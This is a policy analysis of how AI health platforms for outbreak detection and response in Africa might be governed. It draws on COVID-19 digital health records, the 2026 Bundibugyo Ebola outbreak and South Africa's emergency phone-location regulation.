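# Governing AI health platforms for future outbreaks: lessons from digital health in Africa during COVID-19

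## AI health platforms and the institutions that govern them

During the COVID-19 pandemic, African governments deployed software nationally within months to track cases, trace contacts, record vaccinations and inform the public. Most of it did not use artificial intelligence (AI). Some of the tools that health workers now use against outbreaks do, and ministries, regulators and regional bodies have to decide what to require of these tools. The COVID-19 record is their closest precedent, but how much of it applies depends on what a tool does and who has authority over it.

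The World Health Organization (WHO) applies the term "digital health" to any systematic use of computing and data to support health decisions. Watson, Okechukwu and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling digital health in Africa*, count even consumer fitness trackers among its devices. A digital health platform is software, with its data and hosting, that many health facilities or members of the public use for a shared purpose such as case reporting. This narrower term covers a national vaccination register but not a watch that counts its owner's steps.

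An AI health platform is a digital health platform in which a trained model detects, predicts, advises or writes. In ordinary software, programmers write down every rule, such as "if the temperature exceeds 38 degrees, show a warning". A trained model gets its rules from examples. Its developers run thousands of labelled X-rays, or a very large body of text, through a program and adjust the program's internal numbers until the outputs come close to the right ones. An inspector can read and challenge a written rule, but mostly has to check a trained model by running it on cases and counting the errors, and the count may differ between Kinshasa and Cape Town. Ndembi, Rammer and colleagues (2025) warn in *Integrating artificial intelligence into African health systems and emergency response* that a tool will not work across Africa if its developers leave out some of the continent's many population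 groups.

### Three kinds of AI health platform

**Tools that detect or forecast outbreaks.** Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO-hosted system, scans news, social media and, in some countries, local radio for signs of unusual illness. Etien Luc Koua, who manages health emergency intelligence at WHO's Africa office, says in ICT&health's *How data and AI help detect and fight Ebola outbreaks* (2026) that 44 of the 47 countries in the WHO African Region use it. Version 2.0, which reached users at the end of September 2025, added AI, according to the initiative's newsletter (EIOS, 2025). In webinar slides, Morgan (2025) describes radio software that transcribes online and FM broadcasts, using speech recognition models adapted to African languages, and passes the text on for analysis. The slide names two countries, South Sudan and Tanzania.

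Koua, a manager in epidemic intelligence, credits the field with cutting the time to detect an outbreak from seven days to two. This is a manager's assessment of their own field, and epidemic intelligence includes many people who read and check alerts, so the five-day reduction does not measure what AI adds.

Forecasting has a precedent from COVID-19. Ndembi and colleagues describe a project that combined health data with mobile phone location records from 20 African cities. Its models divided the population into connected places and simulated how infection spread between them. Ndembi and colleagues credit the project with showing that people's movements were the key to explaining waves of infection, and so helping officials target scarce resources. They give no figure for the models' accuracy.

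Some AI tools advise health workers or read medical images, for example by suggesting a diagnosis to a nurse or marking a chest X-ray that could show tuberculosis. In Zambia, health workers at a network of front-line facilities entered patients' symptoms in a mobile app that gave them basic clinical prompts, according to Noura Al Ghaithi's opinion piece in TechRadar, *How can AI help stop the next global disease outbreak*. Fixed rules can produce such prompts as well as a trained model can, so the app shows what these tools do but may not have used AI itself. An example from Rwanda more clearly involves AI but is less detailed. Landry Dongmo Tsague, an official of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, says in SciDev.Net's *Q&A* (2025) that AI tools there support telemedicine and real-time decisions through a National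 Health Intelligence Centre.

In Kenya, the non-profit Jacaranda Health built PROMPTS, a text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers. A language model helps sort questions and draft answers, while human staff handle urgent cases. A version for outbreaks would face harder conditions because official advice changes from week to week and rumours spread quickly.

The three groups differ in who encounters an error first. A false alarm from a media scanner goes to an epidemiologist, who spends some hours checking it. Bad advice to a nurse may reach a patient, though the nurse might catch it first. When a chatbot wrongly tells a person with a fever to stay at home, perhaps no one with medical training sees the exchange.

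### From a village report to a national decision

Suppose a man in a village in western Uganda develops a fever and starts vomiting a week after a funeral. A neighbour or a community health worker reports him by toll-free text message, which creates an alert in District Health Information Software 2 (DHIS2).

DHIS2 is open-source software that anyone may use and alter without paying for a licence. Health ministries use it mainly to collect and display totals, such as the number of measles cases in each district each week. Its DHIS2 Tracker component follows individuals, such as patients and people who shared a house with them. Fifty-five countries use DHIS2 for disease surveillance, according to the project's own account of the Ebola response (DHIS2, 2026). None of the steps in that account involves a trained model, but one could be used as early as the text message, to translate it or to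 separate reports of bleeding from questions about clinic hours. A speech-recognition model may detect a local radio station's mention of deaths in the village even before anyone sends a text.

The district surveillance officer receives a notification and checks the report. If it is credible, a team examines the man and takes a sample. A model might rank the day's alerts by urgency, which matters in a district with one working vehicle. It might also advise a nurse on whether to isolate the man.

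The sample goes to a laboratory, and staff enter the result in DHIS2. This step depends on interoperability, the ability of separate systems to exchange data and give it the same meaning. The laboratory may file the sample under a number that the case database lacks, so that a positive result is not linked to the patient's record. Or the systems may exchange data but one may count as "confirmed" a case that the other counts as "probable", which makes the national total wrong without triggering an error message. An experienced clerk may notice the mistake, but a forecasting model that uses the total as input will produce a worse forecast. Koua says that in the current outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), laboratory results flow into a shared case database, and national teams can see new confirmed cases the same day. Watson and colleagues find that many African countries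 still have no national exchange through which health systems can share data.

If the test is positive, contact tracers list everyone the man has been near and follow them for 21 days, the longest that Ebola normally takes to cause symptoms. They can record the visits in DHIS2 Tracker on a tablet. According to DHIS2, teams in remote areas could keep entering data on the tablets without a connection during the DRC's 2025 outbreak. A model could use the records to estimate which district the virus will reach next.

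At the national level, officials use maps and case counts to decide whether to declare an outbreak, where to send teams and whether to screen travellers at the border. WHO's Africa office has launched the Preparedness Data Exchange for this work. The system scores risks using data from many sources, including laboratory trends, climate and media reports. Its AI assistant answers officials' questions in plain language and cites the WHO datasets behind each answer. Epidemiologists "remain central to interpretation", according to WHO Africa's *From data to decisions*. They will need to be, because data passes through several steps between a village and the assistant's answer, and a citation to a dataset does not show that a laboratory result failed to reach it.

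### Who holds which power

No single institution governs a platform of this sort. The division below is typical, though each country's statutes draw the lines a little differently.

| Institution | What it can do | Where its power stops |
|---|---|---|
| Health ministry | Sets health policy, chooses national platforms and funds them, often with donors | Cannot waive data protection or procurement law by itself |
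| National public health institute | Runs surveillance, investigates alerts, advises the minister | Does not usually license products |
| Medical products regulator | Decides whether a company may market a product for medical use, and can withdraw it | Has no say over software outside the legal definition of a medical device |
| Data protection authority | Enforces the law on personal data; in many countries it can fine an organisation or order it to stop | Does not judge whether a tool works |
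| Procurement authority | Sets and polices the rules for public tenders | Has little hold over software that a donor gives free of charge |
| Courts | Can strike down a measure or order a remedy | Act only when someone brings a case |
| Africa CDC | Coordinates and supports African Union members; can declare a continental emergency | Cannot license a product or overrule a ministry |
| WHO Regional Office for Africa | Advises 47 countries and runs shared regional tools | Cannot license a product or overrule a ministry |

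Whether a product regulator reviews an AI health platform depends largely on the definition of a medical device, which usually covers a program that reads X-rays but not case-reporting software. A media scanner such as EIOS does not diagnose patients, so a country can come to rely on one that its product regulator has never reviewed. Ghana's regulator, the Food and Drugs Authority, is itself a user of EIOS. It recently joined the Ghanaian EIOS group, which has more than 50 members from bodies that include the health service, the veterinary directorate and the disaster management agency. The group also looks for foodborne illness and unsafe products.

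In October 2026, a ministry in Ghana was reviewing its digital health strategy for 2023–2027 to take account of AI, according to WHO Africa's *WHO and UNDP support Ghana to integrate artificial intelligence* (2026). The ministry makes the decision, with advice and support from WHO and the United Nations Development Programme.

Many African countries have data protection laws, but Watson and colleagues point to delays in bringing them into effect and to regulators with limited capacity. Constitutional rights to health may also give courts grounds to act. Kenya's constitution gives every person a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and South Africa's gives a right of access to health care services. SFA Foundation's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Global Health in Africa* treats such clauses as a basis for laws on the inequalities that AI may bring. A patient harmed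 by a faulty tool could in principle rely on these rights, alongside the ordinary law of negligence.

Africa CDC and WHO mostly provide support and shared services. In June 2026, they and the Ugandan government launched a joint team to support the Ebola response in Uganda, the DRC and neighbouring countries, under the motto "one team, one plan, and one budget" (Xinhua, *Africa CDC, WHO launch unified platform to support Africa's Ebola response*, 2026). Koua counts 43 countries that send weekly disease reports through a regional platform that WHO's Africa office built on DHIS2. In August 2026, WHO added a Regional Health Data Hub for all 47 countries in the region, which lets governments keep control of their national data (allAfrica, 2026).

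Under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, WHO's Director-General can declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through international spread, and potentially need a coordinated response. The Ebola outbreak that the DRC declared on 15 May 2026 met these criteria. A declaration draws attention and often money, and it comes with temporary recommendations to governments, which are not binding. It does not suspend a country's data protection law or approve a diagnostic tool, so a health minister who wants phone records in an emergency still needs a power in national law to get them.

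### Low-income and middle-income countries

The World Bank defines "low-income country" precisely, though writers on global health use the term loosely. Each July, the Bank sorts economies by the previous year's gross national income per person, converted to US dollars by a method that smooths short-term exchange-rate swings. For the year to June 2027, a low-income country is one with $1,175 or less per person in 2025. The lower-middle-income band runs from there to $4,635 and the upper-middle-income band to $14,375, as Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) sets out. A copy of the July 2026 list, *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026), has 25 low-income economies, of which 21 are African, including the DRC, Uganda, Ethiopia, Rwanda and Malawi.

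Several of the best-documented cases of digital health in Africa come from South Africa, Ghana and Kenya, none of which is a low-income country. Ghana and Kenya are lower-middle-income. South Africa was upper-middle-income on the previous year's World Bank list, and it is not among the six countries that changed group in July 2026, which are listed in the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026).

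What Malawi or the DRC can take from other countries' safeguards depends on what made those safeguards work. A well-drafted contract clause is easy to copy. A safeguard that relied on a data protection office with enough investigators, or on lawyers ready to sue the government, may do very little in a country that has neither. Lessons from failures probably transfer better than lessons from successes. If a safeguard broke down in South Africa, a ministry with a fraction of the money has good reason to expect the same trouble. Poor infrastructure limits AI in particular, because many models run on distant servers. Ndembi and colleagues report that average broadband speed in Africa was about 21 megabits per second in 2023, against a world average of about 73. "You cannot deploy digital tools in places where the basics are missing," says Tsague, referring to electricity and water.

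Income is still a crude guide. Togo left the low-income group in July 2026 mainly because a census cut the estimate of its population by 11.7%, which raised income per head on paper without changing its clinics. Rwanda is a low-income country with a national centre that uses AI. The DRC, also a low-income country, had DHIS2 Tracker ready for the 2026 outbreak within 24 hours. It was able to do this because it had a configuration from the previous outbreak, a local support group that knew the software, and help from the American research organisation RTI International. A country with the same income but none of these should not plan on matching that speed.

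A platform's coverage is often the more useful figure. In Ethiopia, WHO has helped train 390 staff of the national public health institute in mortality surveillance and DHIS2 Tracker. The country's DHIS2 platform had reached 72% of districts by April 2026, according to TechAfrica News' *Today's Bulletin* (2026), but its extension to individual health facilities was still being planned. A model that took its data from that platform would have none from more than a quarter of the country's districts, so it would record an outbreak there as an absence of disease.

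## What African countries scaled during COVID-19 and what lasted

When Guinea detected its first COVID-19 case on 12 March 2020, its surveillance staff already had DHIS2 software in every district. The health ministry had adopted it in 2016, tried it for outbreak surveillance in two regions in 2017 and extended it nationwide by 2019, while still running an older Excel database in parallel. In March 2020 the ministry took a free COVID-19 package from the University of Oslo, which develops DHIS2, and fitted it to the system its staff knew. *Adapting health information systems in crisis settings* (Corvil, Keita and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rollout over the next three years was not entirely smooth. The package needed DHIS2 version 2.32, but Guinea had version 2.30 and did not upgrade until January 2021. For the first ten months, technicians kept three of the package's five components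 working on the older version.

Other fast deployments also built on earlier work. Developers had designed Nigeria's outbreak management system, SORMAS, to address difficulties in the country's Ebola response, and they could adapt its modules to new diseases. A COVID-19 module was ready by January 2020, before Nigeria had found a case, according to *Lessons Learned From Implementing Digital Health Tools to Address COVID-19 in LMICs* (Mason, Lazenby and colleagues, 2022). In South Africa, the non-profit Praekelt had worked with the government for nearly seven years on a messaging service for mothers. Its COVID-19 service ran on WhatsApp and on USSD, a text menu for people without data plans, and phone companies carried the messages for free.

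DHIS2 spread furthest. By the end of 2022, 59 countries worldwide had used it for COVID-19 surveillance, vaccination or both, according to DHIS2's *COVID-19 Surveillance, Response & Vaccine Delivery Toolkit*. The software was free, but the people who installed it had to be paid, and the toolkit credits emergency money from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Norwegian aid agency Norad and the vaccine alliance Gavi.

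Africa CDC also used DHIS2 for a continental system that tracked COVID-19 vaccination in the areas where its own vaccination programme worked. *COVID-19 Vaccination Data Management and Visualization Systems for Improved Decision-Making* (2025) describes about 300 users with different access rights, and four summary dashboards for the agency's leaders. The system's developers wrote the paper, and they credit the system with guiding timely decisions. Running a system for a few hundred staff of one agency is a much smaller task than running a national register, which depends on every vaccinator in every district filling it in.

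*Developing National Information Systems to Monitor COVID-19 Vaccination*, by Brooks, Kim and colleagues, analysed a WHO and UNICEF questionnaire that 188 countries returned. About 68% had set up at least one new system to manage COVID-19 vaccination, and 55% had adapted at least one existing system. The share that built new systems was slightly lower among low-income countries, at 62%. In the WHO African Region, only 11 of the 37 countries that answered a question about governance said they had needed to change their digital health rules for these systems. The others may have had adequate rules already, or may not have had time to check them.

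### How much of the data reached the platforms

Between May and July 2022, more than a year into the vaccination campaigns, WHO's Africa office interviewed officials in 23 countries about how they recorded COVID-19 vaccinations. Twenty-two had installed an electronic platform. Eighteen of those countries recorded individual people, 11 of them using DHIS2 Tracker, and the other four recorded only totals. The remaining country, the Central African Republic, used an Excel sheet.

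Of the 18 countries with electronic individual records, 16 also kept paper registers. Their officials said they had expected that some data would never reach the platform. Only Burundi, with six fixed vaccination sites, and Eswatini, with 14, relied on electronic records alone.

The officials were right to keep paper records, because on average only 61% of a country's fixed vaccination sites used the digital platform and only 58% of individual records were entered in it. The survey's published summary gives 61% as the share of records, but its results section gives 58% for records and 61% for sites. Both averages weight countries equally, so Burundi's six sites count as much as another country's hundreds, and both shares ranged from 2% to 100% across countries. Gambia had the platform at two of its 82 sites, where staff entered only people who needed a certificate to travel.

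Twelve of the 16 countries with incomplete registers tracked their progress with a separate count of totals. Ten of the twelve had a national electronic register but took the figures for their official progress reports from an Excel template.

Every official cited unreliable internet, especially in rural areas, when asked why the platforms worked poorly. Unpaid allowances for data clerks, missing devices and too few clerks each came up in 89% of the interviews. Officials also cited vaccinators' limited data skills (78%), a lack of mobile data bundles (77%), weak supervision (55%) and staff turnover (44%). Most of these problems concern wages and equipment. Offline recording would have helped where internet was unreliable, but only Congo and Eswatini had it among the seven countries that used systems other than DHIS2 Tracker.

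These percentages should be treated with caution. WHO's Africa office invited the 46 countries that were vaccinating, and the 23 that agreed may differ from those that did not. The interviewees were senior ministry staff responsible for the data, and nobody checked their answers against records. Managers in that position are more likely to blame the network than a badly designed form. All 23 countries reported unreliable internet, but that does not show how severe the problem was in each. Some may have lost half their records, and others an afternoon a week. The survey also did not examine whether the entries that arrived were correct.

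Uganda's result is the most useful in the survey. Only 30% of its vaccination sites used the electronic platform, but 70% of individual records reached it. Vaccinators at the other sites filled in paper forms with scannable elements, and a system called Smart Paper Technology read the scans and loaded the data into DHIS2. This left the vaccinators' work almost unchanged and removed the step that was failing elsewhere, manual data entry, which requires a clerk with a device, a connection and an incentive to do the work. The survey gives no error rate for the scanning, which is an important gap because a misread birth date or dose number looks the same as a correct one in the national record.

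### What three years of records looked like in Guinea

The survey measured whether records arrived, and Guinea's database gives some idea of what they contained. The programme behind the database was generous by the region's standards. Corvil and colleagues report that 648 data agents attended 43 week-long training sessions and that the programme handed out 500 tablets, laptops and computers. Support staff were available eight hours a day, seven days a week.

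By December 2022, staff had entered records for 557,886 people who had taken a COVID-19 test, but 27% of these people had no final classification as a case or a non-case. The unclassified share rose as staff gained experience. In the Conakry region it was 7% in 2020 and had reached 43% by 2022, while in the rest of the country it climbed from 6% to 34%. Corvil and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The vaccination campaign may have drawn effort away from finishing test records, since three quarters of the trained agents worked at vaccination sites and only 24 people worked in laboratories.

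Missing entries distort results as well as reducing the amount of data. The database holds 575 deaths among 40,961 confirmed cases, a fatality rate of 1.4%. But staff recorded an outcome for only 56% of confirmed cases, and among those the rate is 2.5%. The true rate depends on what happened to the other 18,000 people, whose records give no outcome. Among those who died, only 14% had an entry for diabetes and 15% for hypertension, too few to tell how much either condition raised the risk.

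The data were still good enough to act on. In the first 13 weeks of 2022, 42 of the 47 patients admitted to intensive care were unvaccinated against COVID-19. Partly because of this, the national health security agency and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran a campaign in Conakry from July to September that reached more than 500,000 people at high risk. Corvil and colleagues report that full vaccination rose from 73% to 95% among people aged 50 or over, and from 0% to 72% among people with tuberculosis.

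The second of those increases probably overstates the real gain. Nearly three quarters of the city's older people had already had two doses, so it is unlikely that none of the 8,544 tuberculosis patients had. It is more likely that vaccinators had not been recording tuberculosis before the campaign began, and that an unknown part of the increase reflects better record-keeping.

Guinea at first used DHIS2 to text all laboratory test results to patients automatically. It later limited these messages to negative results and had positive results delivered in person by health workers, who could answer questions, correct misconceptions and start listing contacts. Automating the negative results gave staff time for these visits.

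### What was still running afterwards

In 2022, Brooks and colleagues asked countries what they planned to do with their newly built vaccination systems. Of the 127 countries that had built any, 60 (47%) had extended or planned to extend at least one to other vaccines, and 123 had at least one that they intended to keep for COVID-19 vaccines alone. Countries could report a plan to extend a system without carrying it out. A COVID-only system is likely to end with the vaccination campaign, because there is little reason to fund it afterwards.

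It is hard to know how many tools survive, because failures are rarely reported. Karamagi, Muneene and colleagues (2022), in *eHealth or e-Chaos*, catalogued 738 digital health tools from sub-Saharan Africa between 2011 and 2021. They found heavy duplication within and between countries, and no reports of tools failing at the pilot stage. They suspect that implementers do not report failures because they fear how funders would react. They classed 53% of the tools as "established", meaning at least two years old and due to continue, but this figure is probably too high. The stages in their table add up to 1,005 entries for 738 tools, apparently because a tool counts once for each part of the health system it serves, and 39% of those entries are established.

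Mason and colleagues studied eight successful tools, chosen for their scale, impact, sustainability and the availability of information. Four were African, from Burkina Faso, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda. Even in this select group, few had secure funding or a rigorous way to measure their effect. The study used proxies for health outcomes, such as the time to deployment and the number of laboratories connected. It concludes that the tools succeeded because of user-centred design, government-led partnerships and adaptable software. This is plausible, but the study included no failures, so it cannot show that failed tools lacked these features. The researchers worked for Gates Ventures, Bill Gates's private office, which has an interest in global health but does not sell these tools.

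Guinea kept more of what it built than was typical. The ministry created permanent posts for data entry and for the local experts who fix problems, added laboratory results for other diseases, and discouraged donors from paying for rival tools. It has since shut down the old Excel system. When Ebola returned in February 2021, the health security agency adapted DHIS2 Tracker again, building on its COVID-19 module (Eggers, Martel and colleagues, 2022, *Implementing a DHIS2 Ebola virus disease module*). The DRC could start Tracker within 24 hours in 2026 because it, too, could build on earlier work.

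Corvil and colleagues call the gains "fragile", even though several of them helped build the system and have reason to present it well. Equipment wears out, and the power often comes from ageing generators. Dependence on outside support is another weakness, as Kenya found in 2025.

### Few of these tools used AI

The 23-country survey lists none of its platforms as an AI tool. The closest is Uganda's form scanner, which recognised marks on paper and may or may not have used a trained model. Among Mason and colleagues' four African cases, Terre des hommes, the charity behind the Burkina Faso tool, was working with partners on machine learning to give health workers recommendations and to forecast epidemics. In Uganda, an app for community health workers used predictive modelling to identify people likely to need a visit. The study reports no accuracy figures for either. It cites a trial in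 which the Ugandan programme cut deaths of children under five by 27%, but those results date from 2014 and concern the app as a whole. Apart from these and the forecasts built on phone movement data, the tools recorded during COVID-19 were forms, databases, dashboards and text messages.

The findings about data apply even more strongly to AI. A register that holds 58% of vaccinations can still issue a certificate to everyone in it, but a model trained on that register learns only from the people recorded, who in Gambia were travellers. A model trained on Guinea's records to predict who will die would learn only from the 56% of patients whose outcomes were recorded. If those were mostly hospital patients, its predictions for people at home could be badly wrong, and testing it on more records from the same database would not reveal the problem.

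The findings about labour also apply to AI platforms, because somebody still has to record that a patient came in, and in 2022 many of the people who did this job were waiting for their pay. AI that transcribes speech or reads handwriting might do for other countries what scannable forms did for Uganda. This use of AI is less exciting than outbreak prediction, but on this evidence it may be a better one, because the platforms broke down at the point where data was recorded.

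The comparison with AI starts to fail when a tool has to be adapted to a new disease. A technician can turn a COVID-19 form into an Ebola form by changing the fields, and a colleague can check the result in an afternoon. A model trained to recognise COVID-19 from thousands of patients has learned nothing about Ebola, and there are few patients to learn from in the first weeks of an outbreak. General-purpose language models partly avoid this problem because they can work from written guidance on a disease without further training. They will produce answers on the first day, but nobody will know then how often those answers are wrong.

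This is also why the emergency approach of launching first and repairing later is a poor guide for AI. Guinea's data managers could see the gaps in their database because a missing outcome left an empty cell, and they could call the site to ask about it. A triage model given the same incomplete record usually returns a score anyway, and the nurse reading it may have no sign that anything was missing. Mason and colleagues could learn something about a register from its launch speed and user numbers, but those measures don't show whether a model's scores are accurate, which is what its users most need to know.

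Two COVID-19 practices transfer almost unchanged to AI health platforms. Guinea automated routine messages about test results but sent a person when the news was bad, and the same rule would suit a health chatbot. Sixteen countries kept their paper registers in working order because they assumed that their new platform would not catch everything. For an AI triage tool, the equivalent is a nurse who can still do triage without it, and maintaining that skill takes practice and supervision that a ministry has to pay for.

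### The 2026 Ebola outbreak

The outbreak that the DRC declared on 15 May 2026 is a hard test of what countries inherited from their COVID-19 response. The cause is the Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus, and no licensed vaccine or treatment for it existed when the outbreak began. By 2 December 2026, the DRC had 12,550 confirmed cases, including 6,209 deaths, across 69 health zones in eight provinces, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). Transmission was still active in 44 of those zones. Confirmed cases had grown 2.7-fold in 16 weeks, from 4,665 on 12 August. In late August, the European infectious disease society ESCMID already ranked it the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases, in its *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026).

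The software is largely the same generation that was used during COVID-19. Koua lists DHIS2, Tracker and EIOS in the interview with ICT&health, and says staff use them every day to look for signals in provinces with and without cases. The Early Warning, Alert and Response System (EWARS) also tracks new signals. A central mobile phone platform stores and sorts alerts from every source, including villagers, and dashboards track treatment centres and border crossings.

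Sorting alerts takes a lot of work. During the DRC's 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic, an EWARS installation in a single health zone, Beni, received 194,768 alerts. Health workers judged 30,728 of them to be suspected cases, and 804 were confirmed or probable Ebola, about one alert in 240. A model that ranked alerts well could save health workers a great deal of walking, but even slightly poor ranking could place a real case behind thousands of other alerts.

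Contact follow-up remains the weak point. On 15 May, teams had listed 65 contacts. WHO (2026) reported that by 12 August they had 20,740 to follow and saw 84% of them in a day. In the eight weeks to early December, the weekly follow-up rate was between 79% and 84%, below the 95% target. WHO blames factors including insecurity, displacement, fear, a lack of transport for supervisors and poor mobile network coverage. Tablets that work offline make poor coverage less of a problem, but they can't get teams past a road that an armed group has closed. In August, WHO said that "transmission is occurring faster than case detection and isolation", in a statement carried by Global Issues' *Ebola tracing improves in DR Congo* (2026).

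The case data can also mislead forecasting software. A chart of cases by reporting date shows a huge spike on 22 July because, according to a WHO note, staff finished reconciling their records that day and added cases from earlier in the outbreak. A forecasting model that used the daily numbers would register a sudden surge unless someone had moved those cases back to the correct dates.

AI has mostly been added on top of these systems. In November 2026, WHO's Africa office added a question-and-answer function to its polio dashboards (Okafor, 2026, *WHO Africa adds AI to dashboards to speed district-level polio surveillance*). An officer can ask for virus detections by district and get a map and a summary, without searching and cleaning the data by hand. The dashboards still depend on weekly reports from 47 countries, and the new function doesn't make those reports more complete.

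The boldest claim for AI in this outbreak is that WHO Africa's risk-scoring system, the Preparedness Data Exchange, "accurately predicted" Ebola's spillover into Uganda and gave the country a chance to get ahead of it, according to WHO Foundation's *Prepare, Predict, Act*. The system also draws on data about deforestation, the bushmeat trade and people's movements. A companion article, *Why AI Will Speed up the Next Ebola Response* (2026), reports that on 15 May the system put the probability of Ebola spreading to Uganda at 80%, and that laboratory tests there then confirmed cases.

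The dates do not support that. In its first notice on the outbreak, WHO (2026) records that an elderly man from the DRC entered a private hospital in Uganda on 11 May and died on 14 May, and that a Ugandan laboratory confirmed the virus on 15 May. The virus had therefore been in Uganda for at least four days when the system issued its 80% forecast. The forecast was also not difficult, because there was a large outbreak in a mining and trading province on the Ugandan border. Nor can a single event show that the 80% figure was accurate. Testing that would require many such forecasts, to see whether spread followed about four in five of them. The WHO Foundation, which raises money for WHO, was also making a case to donors.

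Uganda contained its Ebola outbreak, with 20 cases and two deaths. Gavi's *How Uganda ended its Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak* (2026) traces the response to the laboratory result from a man who had died. The health ministry quarantined his contacts at the hospital, opened an isolation unit within six hours, sent surveillance teams to the border the same day and had mobile laboratories in two border towns within 24 hours. Fifteen of the 20 cases had come from the DRC. This was Uganda's ninth Ebola outbreak, and its officials already knew how to respond.

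### Seven days to two

Koua's statement that epidemic intelligence has cut detection time from seven days to two is hard to reconcile with all this. Whether the two are compatible depends on when the count starts, and WHO moved its estimate of when the outbreak began earlier as it investigated. Its first notice put the earliest known symptoms at 24 April. On 20 May, WHO officials told a briefing that the virus had circulated for "a couple months" and that the first confirmed death was on 20 April, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In August, WHO's Africa director, Mohamed Janabi, said that genome sequencing placed the start in February, according to Semafor's *Ebola spread undetected for months, WHO says* (2026). Sequencing can date an outbreak because a virus mutates at a fairly steady rate, so the differences between patients' samples indicate how long ago their viruses shared an ancestor.

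| Where the clock starts | Date in 2026 | Time to confirmation on 15 May | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of transmission | February | About three months | Semafor |
| First confirmed death | 20 April | 25 days | Insurance Journal |
| First symptoms known in mid-May | 24 April | 21 days | WHO |
| Alert to WHO about unexplained deaths | 5 May | 10 days | WHO |
| Field investigation | 13 May | 2 days | WHO |

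Only the last stretch took two days. By then there were 246 suspected cases and 80 deaths.

If most outbreaks in the region are of measles or cholera, which health workers recognise easily, typical detection may well have become much faster even though a rare virus went undetected for months. But in that case a faster average is not reassuring, because the harm comes from the exceptions. The average also leaves out outbreaks that nobody ever identifies, since they have no detection time.

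BEACON, a surveillance programme at Boston University, uses AI to help find reports of unusual illness. In March and April, it logged four clusters in the region that looked like haemorrhagic fever. *Regional signals preceding the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (Bhadelia, Gikandi and Lassmann, 2026) describes all four. One was a suspected Ebola case in North Kivu, with no published result. Another was a death in Kasaï, where others were also ill and an Ebola test came back negative. In Burundi, 35 people fell ill and five died, and tests for more than 200 pathogens found nothing. South Sudan had three suspected cases, whose first tests were also negative. No cause has been publicly reported for any of the four clusters.

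Bhadelia and colleagues, who run BEACON, do not claim that the clusters belonged to the Bundibugyo outbreak, and the one in Kasaï was far from it. WHO itself had announced the South Sudan cases, so the software was not always ahead of officials. In all four clusters, people noticed the cases, investigators went out, and the standard tests were negative, but the public record contains nothing further.

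Nearly the same thing happened in Ituri. Health workers took samples on 5 May, the day of the alert. The provincial laboratory in Bunia tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola Xpert test, which does not detect Bundibugyo virus, and all were negative. The virus was identified only after samples reached the national laboratory in Kinshasa. Doctors had mistaken some early cases for malaria or typhoid. Better media scanning would have changed little, and an AI tool could have made matters worse. A model that treats laboratory results as the truth would have counted the 20 negatives as evidence against Ebola and given a lower priority to the next alert from Mongbwalu, where the first deaths had occurred.

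WHO wants every country to be able to detect and understand a new health threat within 24 hours by 2030, partly by using AI, according to allAfrica's *WHO Launches 5-Year Strategy for Faster Health Threat Detection* (2026). The strategy also covers genome sequencing, which can identify a virus that a standard test misses and which was in short supply in Bunia in early May.

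## Writing the legal rules for emergency health and phone data

Contact tracers need names and addresses, and in 2020 several governments decided that tracers needed phone records too. The power to demand this information has to come from national law, which ministries tend to write in a hurry. Ghana issued its rule on phone data on 23 March 2020, eleven days after its first two cases, and South Africa issued one on 2 April. Judges have since ruled on Ghana's rule, and South Africa's remained in force until it expired, so it is now possible to examine how both rules fared as well as what they said.

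### South Africa's regulation 11H, clause by clause

Donnelly explains in *Can we trust big brother?* that police in South Africa ordinarily need a magistrate's approval to get stored location records from a phone company, and a High Court judge's approval for continuous live tracking. An early set of pandemic directions to phone companies did not require a warrant, according to an advocacy comment by the investigative centre amaBhungane in Daily Maverick. Regulation 11H did not require one either, but its drafters put limits on the power it granted.

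The regulation, which Acts Online's *Regulations Issued in terms of Section 27(2) of the Disaster Management Act* reproduces in full, begins by requiring the national health department to keep a database of everyone who took a COVID-19 test, whatever the result. The database had to include each person's name, identity or passport number, addresses, phone number and test results, and the contacts of anyone who tested positive. Laboratories and people taking samples had to submit the information they had. Certain hotels and other lodgings had to do the same for every guest during the lockdown, and include a copy of an identity document. The list of required information opens with "including but not limited to", so the database could hold more than the list named.

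Only the Director-General of Health, the department's most senior official, could demand phone location data. The demand had to be in writing, but the phone's owner got no warning. It could cover anyone known or reasonably suspected to have COVID-19 or to have been in contact with such a person. Phone companies had to comply promptly. The regulation gave nobody the right to listen to calls or read messages.

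Officials could use the location data only to fight COVID-19 "through the contact tracing process". Kate O'Regan, the retired judge who oversaw the scheme, confirmed this reading in an interview reported in BusinessLIVE's *Cellphone data can be used only for combating disease, says Covid-19 judge* (2020).

The six-week limit on keeping location data is weaker than it looks because it applied only to data outside the tracing database. Anything relevant to contact tracing had to go into the database, where it could stay under the person's name until the emergency ended. Malinga (2022) reported for the news site ITWeb that the emergency lasted 750 days. If tracers located someone's phone in April 2020, the department could lawfully still hold the record in May 2022.

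The regulation provided for a judge to review location tracking afterwards, rather than requiring a court to approve it beforehand. The judge, Kate O'Regan, had served on the Constitutional Court for 15 years, according to the South African Government's *Minister Ronald Lamola appoints Justice Kate O’regan as Coronavirus COVID-19 Designate Judge*. Every week, the Director-General had to send her the names and details of everyone whose location the department had obtained. She could recommend changes to three ministers, who did not have to accept her recommendations. The weekly report did not have to explain why officials needed a person's location or whether it had helped them find anybody, so she could not tell from the required information whether the tracking was necessary.

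The department had to complete its remaining duties within six weeks of the emergency's end. It had to notify everyone whose location it had obtained. It also had to remove identifying details from the database, keep the de-identified version only for "research, study and teaching purposes", and destroy any data that still identified people. It then had to report to O'Regan, who could at that point give binding directions. The report and her directions would go to Parliament.

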